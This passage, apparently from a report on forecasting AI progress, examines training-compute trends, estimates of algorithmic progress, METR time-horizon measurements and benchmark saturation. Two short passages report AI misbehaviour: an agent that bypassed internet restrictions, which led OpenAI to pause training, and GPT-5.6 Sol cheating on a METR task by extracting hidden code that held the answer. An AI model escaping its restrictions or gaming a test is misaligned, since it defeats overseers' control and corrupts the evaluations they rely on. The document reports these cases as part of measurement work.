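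Epoch checked the trend of training compute growing four to five times a year by extrapolating from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4's release in March 2023. This gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's separate estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25.

### Estimating compute that companies do not disclose

Most leading AI companies no longer publish how much compute they use. If a model's size and the amount of training text are known, the compute follows from a standard approximation:

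training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition process the token, and about four more operations work out how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Another method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and the length of the training run.

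When a developer doesn't disclose these inputs, Epoch infers them from press reports, company statements and information about data centres. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), for example, Josh You used OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts to estimate that it had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That total limits how large a training run could have been, but OpenAI divides the chips among training, experiments and customers. An estimator can also compare a model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This requires an assumption about how efficient the model's algorithms are, so the result can't be used to measure algorithmic progress.

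Many models have no compute estimate; Epoch had figures for 44 of the 70 notable new models in 2023. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Data on closed models after early 2025 are limited, and there seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. The fivefold trend is therefore well measured up to early 2025 and partly an assumption after that. Growth in spending and capacity is at least consistent with it. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year.

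### Measuring algorithmic progress

If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, developers can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published an early estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020. They looked for networks that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with less training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the same result as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year.

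Estimates of algorithmic progress based on a single accuracy threshold are fragile because they can vary widely with the threshold chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. At 88%, near the best results of the time, it halved every 20 days, because few models had reached that level and all of them were recent. The paper's overall estimate of the halving time was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

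In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. They fitted an equation relating a model's error to its size, its training data and its date, and counted improvement associated with the date, rather than with size or data, as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), or fell about threefold a year.

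The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. But developers with better algorithms often have more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Anson Ho, the study's lead researcher, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and called this criticism potentially devastating, because true growth might be up to nine times slower. An interval recalculated with newer data runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a narrower range of twofold to sixfold, citing a 2024 study that is probably this one.

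A later study allowed for more kinds of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

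To find k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share algorithms and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is a gain of about sixfold a year. But using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one, and the full range was 1 to 50. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in k changes the result a lot, and k was estimated from twelve models by one company.

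*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. Its author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of test scores, he recorded every model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line through them. Across levels, the training compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and an average of about 60-fold.

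These lines often have only a few points, and some slopes are implausibly steep, with one level giving a fall of about 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's gain would be more than 200-million-fold. Critics also pointed out that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had used a lot of compute for what they could do, which made their successors look unusually efficient. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold a year but the median stayed at 16. His best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

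### Where the gains come from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had implied for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model and replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the older design, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their benefits partly overlapped.

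The researchers then tested the transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies today's language models, against the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets of about 10^22 FLOP, the early transformer's efficiency advantage is 352-fold. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 finding that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

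This is a long extrapolation, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the 352-fold advantage is supposed to apply. An earlier version of the calculation gave a total of 6,930, twice the current one. The experiments also left out training methods applied after a model has learned to predict text. The small-scale comparison is more reliable than the total, and on its own it shows that some algorithmic gains increase with compute.

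That creates a problem for the formula at the start of this section, which multiplies compute growth by algorithmic progress as if the two were independent. For example, if someone measures mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, against an LSTM, their measured efficiency rises 63% a year as developers scale them up. The same models have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so they show no yearly progress when measured against it. If compute stopped growing, the 63% yearly gain would disappear even if research continued.

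Slower compute growth could also delay algorithmic advances. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious and treats such advances as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

Better data may explain another large share of algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. Ho finds that hard to attribute to architecture alone. Developers now filter training text carefully and train on text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. Such gains count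 as algorithmic progress if one leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

### Why the estimates differ and which one a forecast needs

| Study | Performance held fixed | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2.1× |
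| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | about 6× |
| MIRI | Index of test scores, with the most efficient models | 16× to 60× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure performance on different tasks. Developers train models to do well on benchmarks, so the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score can fall faster than the compute needed to predict ordinary text. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives an even lower figure, about 1.6-fold, but it holds model size and data fixed and so excludes gains from better data.

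Matching existing models is also easier than advancing the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. But progress shared across the field accounted for only a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or around 3.5-fold a year. The rest came from particular companies and models, and at the frontier 80–90% of performance came from compute.

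That last figure may be too high. It comes from comparing Llama 2 70B in 2023 with GPT-4.5 in 2025 and assuming that compute rose almost 5,000-fold. Llama 2's published size and training data imply about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 5,000-fold rise would put GPT-4.5 near 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. Llama 2 was also not at the frontier in 2023, since GPT-4 was already out and had used over twenty times as much compute.

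To forecast when a new milestone will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how much further better algorithms can take the largest training runs. MIRI's numbers measure how soon others can cheaply reproduce what a leading model already does. They matter for how quickly dangerous abilities spread, but using them as g would make the forecast date much too early. The 2024 estimate is probably too low for recent years because it leaves out training after the text-prediction stage. Ho's best guess, which includes that training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgment that he says might change from day to day.

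The width of the interval for algorithmic progress has a large effect on forecast dates. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, a gap of five orders of magnitude closes in five years with twofold annual algorithmic progress, 4.3 years with threefold, 2.9 years with tenfold, and 2.1 years with fiftyfold.

### Why training compute has become a weaker signal

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. But it is 0.56 points ahead on Ho and colleagues' combined score, about as much as the frontier normally gains in a year. Mertens and colleagues found that compute drives the frontier, but their data end with GPT-4.5, so the finding may not hold for later models.

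Much of the improvement came from using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. One estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates this step with a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute. Reasoning models need more computation each time someone uses them, so how much they can do also depends on how many chips a company can spare to run them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

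The final training run is also a small part of what companies spend. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. A company that makes better use of its experiments can build a stronger model without a larger run. Total compute at the leading companies may therefore be a better input for forecasts than the size of the final run, although no known scaling law links it to model ability.

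The size of training runs still matters. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could expand reinforcement learning at the current pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their hardware. After that, further growth depends on new chips again.

### What could slow the inputs

Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer fixes most of the chips and algorithms at the start and a run that begins later can use better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor r each year, a run of L years that ends on a given date delivers effective compute proportional to L × r^(−L), which is largest when L = 1/ln(r). Epoch AI uses annual factors of 1.35 for chips and 3 for algorithms, which gives r = 4.05 and a best length of 8.6 months. On current trends, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September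 2029. Growth in physical compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers bought more chips to compensate. With Ho's figure of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, the best length is 4.6 months, so the limit might already apply.

Money is a harder limit. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to a trillion dollars a year, and it would have to more than double annually for compute to keep quadrupling. You thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, progress would slow but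 not stop, since companies would keep adding chips and improving their methods. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is already growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Electricity could become scarce at about the same time. When Epoch projected training runs to 2030, they needed such an unreasonable amount of power that Epoch lowered its assumptions about investment. Its median scenario still has a $200 billion cluster in 2030, after which shortages of power and chips limit spending growth to 20% a year. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year and training runs staying the same length, compute would then grow only 1.6-fold a year. The next two years are easier to predict, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and outsiders can see many of them under construction.

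Fast processors also need memory that supplies data quickly enough, and three companies make nearly all of the specialised memory chips. Memory has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year as of March 2026, faster than computing power.

Data could run short as well. Under Chinchilla scaling, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much training text each year, which is faster than people write it. Developers can reuse text, generate it with other models or build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions on data, including such tasks. Practice tasks may make up for the missing text, but relying on them makes progress depend on how well the skills models learn from them carry over to other work.

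In 2026, developers also chose to slow down. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and had held its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped other training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

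If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 6% in two weeks. A short pause at one company therefore hardly changes a forecast for the whole field, and other companies can carry on during it. Long pauses at several companies could delay a milestone by months or years, but past growth rates don't show how likely such pauses are.

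## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

A forecaster who extrapolates compute still has to guess how much of it a milestone requires. Forecasters can instead extrapolate what AI systems can do. The best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the time humans need for the tasks an AI can complete. A forecaster can pick a length that seems sufficient for a milestone, such as a month or a year, and estimate when the trend will reach it.

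### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses about 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files contains a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a financial testing program run 30 times as fast. A program scores every task.

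The researchers first timed professionals on the tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and no prior knowledge of the task they were given. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

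Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and the fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The larger β is, the more steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

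t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that β, the curve implies a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task and a 98% horizon of about one minute, though the 98% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied, almost error-free tasks of each length.

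A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and models usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model.

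### The trend and its doubling times

The researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on this scale means a constant doubling time. The 2025 paper found that horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

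In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models could complete. It combined these results with its old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time now depended heavily on the trend's starting year. It was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

Some of this apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 onward and 109 days from 2024 onward. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The shorter periods also contain few models, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it was based on seven models.

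In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program, which had penalized steep curves. The penalty flattened the curves and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days. Still, figures published before and after the correction are not closely comparable.

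| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Estimate made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Before the correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | Before the correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Before the correction |
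| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | After the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | After the correction |

Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gives roughly four months, and the AI Futures Project uses 4 to 4.5 months.

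### From sixteen hours to a working year

Suppose that an AI needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and that the best horizon in March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, was 16 hours. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 125, which takes about seven doublings. At 89 days per doubling, this takes 1.7 years, until late 2027. At four months per doubling, it takes 2.3 years, until mid-2028, and at 196 days it takes 3.7 years, until the end of 2029.

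*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the same 2,000-hour mark. It estimates uncertainty by refitting the line to 10,000 random resamples of the models. The resulting ranges reflect variation among models but not uncertainty about METR's tasks, and they are conditional on the trend continuing.

The forecast also depends on the target length. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background as they do. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, even the slow trend, which doubles every 196 days, would reach it around the start of 2028. This date is earlier because models released after the paper improved faster than its fitted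 line.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, 50% success | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 2,000 hours, 80% success | 9.0 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 4.8 years |
| 20,000 hours, 50% success | 10.3 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 5.5 years |

The 20,000-hour row is more realistic than it looks. When METR tested some repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people who are new to them. If the milestone requires a year's work (2,000 hours) by an engineer who knows the company's code, the target on that scale could be 10,000 to 36,000 hours. That adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at the four-month rate.

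The 80% row starts from four hours, the figure Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Requiring 80% success would therefore delay the date by a roughly fixed period. A fourfold gap is two doublings, which take six months on the fastest trend and thirteen on the slowest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a tenfold gap, so the delay also depends on the starting model.

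In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR mostly measured wider gaps between the two horizons, as one would expect if some tasks are much harder for models than others of the same length.

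Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. METR gives 98% as the sort of rate that makes automation worthwhile when mistakes are serious and hard to notice. Doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work a company can hand over to AI, because the remaining failures may take people longer to find and repair.

### Few tasks at the long end

METR's January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours, so an extrapolation to 2,000 hours goes to almost 70 times the length of the longest task the models had been tested on. By February, METR (2026) described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do most of it.

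The task lengths are noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose length the researchers overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would delay the extrapolated date by about half a doubling time, or two months if horizons double every four months.

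Near the top of the range, a handful of results can change the estimate by that much. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has published. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR traced the difference almost entirely to a few machine-learning tasks of a kind the model is generally good at. Failing easy tasks can also raise the estimate. If the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and with so few long tasks to constrain it, the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

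The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the related complaint that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months later and was obviously better. Kwa and colleagues' partial answer was that if a collection happens to contain unusually hard tasks, the estimates for all models fall together, so the slope of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. This answer is weaker if the errors grow with task length. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it could also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

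METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in 32 months from the lower end of that interval and 21 months from the upper end. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its tasks.

Cheating caused an even larger problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

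At the four-month rate, a year-long horizon would take about two and a half years to reach from the first estimate and less than a year from the last. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of earlier models. A forecast based on that judgment would use the trend to interpret the measurement, so Sol adds almost no independent evidence about whether the trend has continued.

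Some forecasters have extended the series indirectly, using benchmark scores. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This method works without long test tasks, which are scarce, but it assumes that the relation between index points and horizons still holds where METR could no longer measure horizons well.

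METR published new evaluations on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

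### Easily checked tasks and other work

The November results fit an argument that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, made earlier in the year. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looks at software projects that need few new ideas and that a program can easily check. It estimates that public models in March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these projects, around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. The author had previously expected a factor of only about four.

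When work is easy to check, a model can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat for as long as its budget lasts. A bad decision delays the project but rarely ruins it, because the tests expose the mistake. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, but the model cannot always check its work against the score while it is working. Easy checking also helps developers, who can use the same kind of test to reward a model during training.

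In two of the author's trials, models worked almost unaided on software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. They seemed to complete 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code was of low quality. On an AI research problem that was also easy to check but needed good ideas, models in the same set-up made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. The author kept the projects secret and estimated how long people would take, so the factor of 20 is a rough personal judgment. The contrast between the projects is more informative because the set-up was the same.

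If horizons doubled at the same rate on every kind of task, these gaps would only shift the dates. A 20-fold gap is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months if horizons double every four months. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, which would put that skill about two years behind. In the 2025 paper, models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those in changing environments, but improved on them at a similar rate. As with any benchmark, these results may not carry over to ordinary work.

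Redwood's author doubts that AI's judgment improves at the same rate as its software skills. He thinks that a model's ability to tell which ideas are good comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Progress toward a milestone that depends on judgment would then fall further behind the software trend over time. He nevertheless raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because horizons on the easily checked projects seemed to be growing faster than exponentially.

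### Exponential or faster growth

METR fitted three curves to its data from 2019 to March 2025: a straight line, an exponential curve, and a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also considered a logistic curve, which levels off, but rejected it because the data showed no sign of slowing, so the level at which growth would stop could not be estimated. One might also expect steady exponential growth when compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow by roughly constant factors, although no theory requires horizons to follow them.

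The argument for faster growth is that longer projects require few additional skills. For example, someone who can do a one-year project can usually do a two-year one. Similarly, an AI that notices its mistakes and recovers from them could keep working indefinitely, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if AI is going to reach that point, each doubling must eventually become easier than the last.

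Small changes from one doubling time to the next add up over seven doublings, which is why a single setting has such a large effect on the AI Futures Project's dates. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If the others take equally long, a 2,000-hour horizon is 28 months away. If each is 10% shorter than the last, it is 21 months away, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each is 10% longer, it is 38 months away.

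In the record since 2019, the doubling time gets shorter the later one starts counting. This could mean that growth is faster than exponential, or that an exponential trend became steeper once, around 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Deciding between these explanations would require precise horizons for the 2026 models, which METR had the most trouble measuring.

METR's finding that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 offers some support for continued acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR also warned that the index behind the finding covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam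 cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. If spending is the main cause, the speed-up should fade when spending growth slows, whereas a speed-up driven by AI could reinforce itself.

Even if the time-horizon curve were measured perfectly, it would be unclear how much improvement a doubling represents. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared difficulty with the time humans take. Longer tasks were harder overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results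 on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did.

METR's trend mostly holds after this correction. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time, the points almost coincided with METR's after rescaling. Extending the trend is harder, because the relation between task length and difficulty may change beyond 30 hours. If 200-hour and 2,000-hour tasks are almost equally hard for models, horizons could rise sharply while ability improves at its usual pace. Redwood's author thinks he has seen this pattern on easily checked software. Difficulty could also rise more steeply with length than before, because most projects that take people months involve working with others, which METR's original tasks did not.

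## Benchmark scores, combined indices and real-world work

Apart from METR's time horizon, most measurements of AI ability come from ordinary benchmarks, which report the percentage of items that a model gets right. These scores rise too unevenly to show how far along AI is, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that AI has covered two-fifths of the distance.

### Why one benchmark is a poor clock

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. They stay near 0% while a test is far too hard, even though models can improve a lot during that time. They climb quickly once the models' ability reaches the difficulty of the questions, then flatten near 100%. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which left little room for the test to measure further improvement. GPT-4 scored only 1% on a practice version of the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school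 students, while GPT-5 scored 91% on it in 2025. GPT-5 scored 27% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by mathematicians.

With a fixed number of questions, test designers can widen a benchmark's useful range only by making it less precise. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a thousand questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely within a narrow band. Spreading the same questions over many difficulties covers a wider band, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

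AI scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of the original FrontierMath, rose through nearly the full range in 14 months. Tier 4 began as 50 research-level problems, some of which could take an expert weeks to solve.

| Date | Best score | Model | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | Best model at launch | Original |
| October 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro | Original |
| March 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original |
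| September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected |

The first and last scores are from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The other two are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

In March 2026, a straight line through the scores so far would have reached 100% around June 2027. An S-curve gives a better forecast. If scores follow an S-curve, their log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), follow a straight line, and extending that line by six months gives 79% for September. This is still too low, partly because Epoch corrected the test in the meantime.

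Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The next test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, or 3%. The same model scored 97.6% on another mathematics test, and neither score measures how it compares with a human mathematician.

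### Faulty tasks, leaked answers and the software around a model

Epoch's June 2026 revision, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If no model could get credit for any of these 19, the highest possible score on the old test was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been around 60% of the sound problems. That is the extreme case, since a model can sometimes get a flawed problem marked right. Still, the jump from 38% to 97.6% combines a better model with a better test, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

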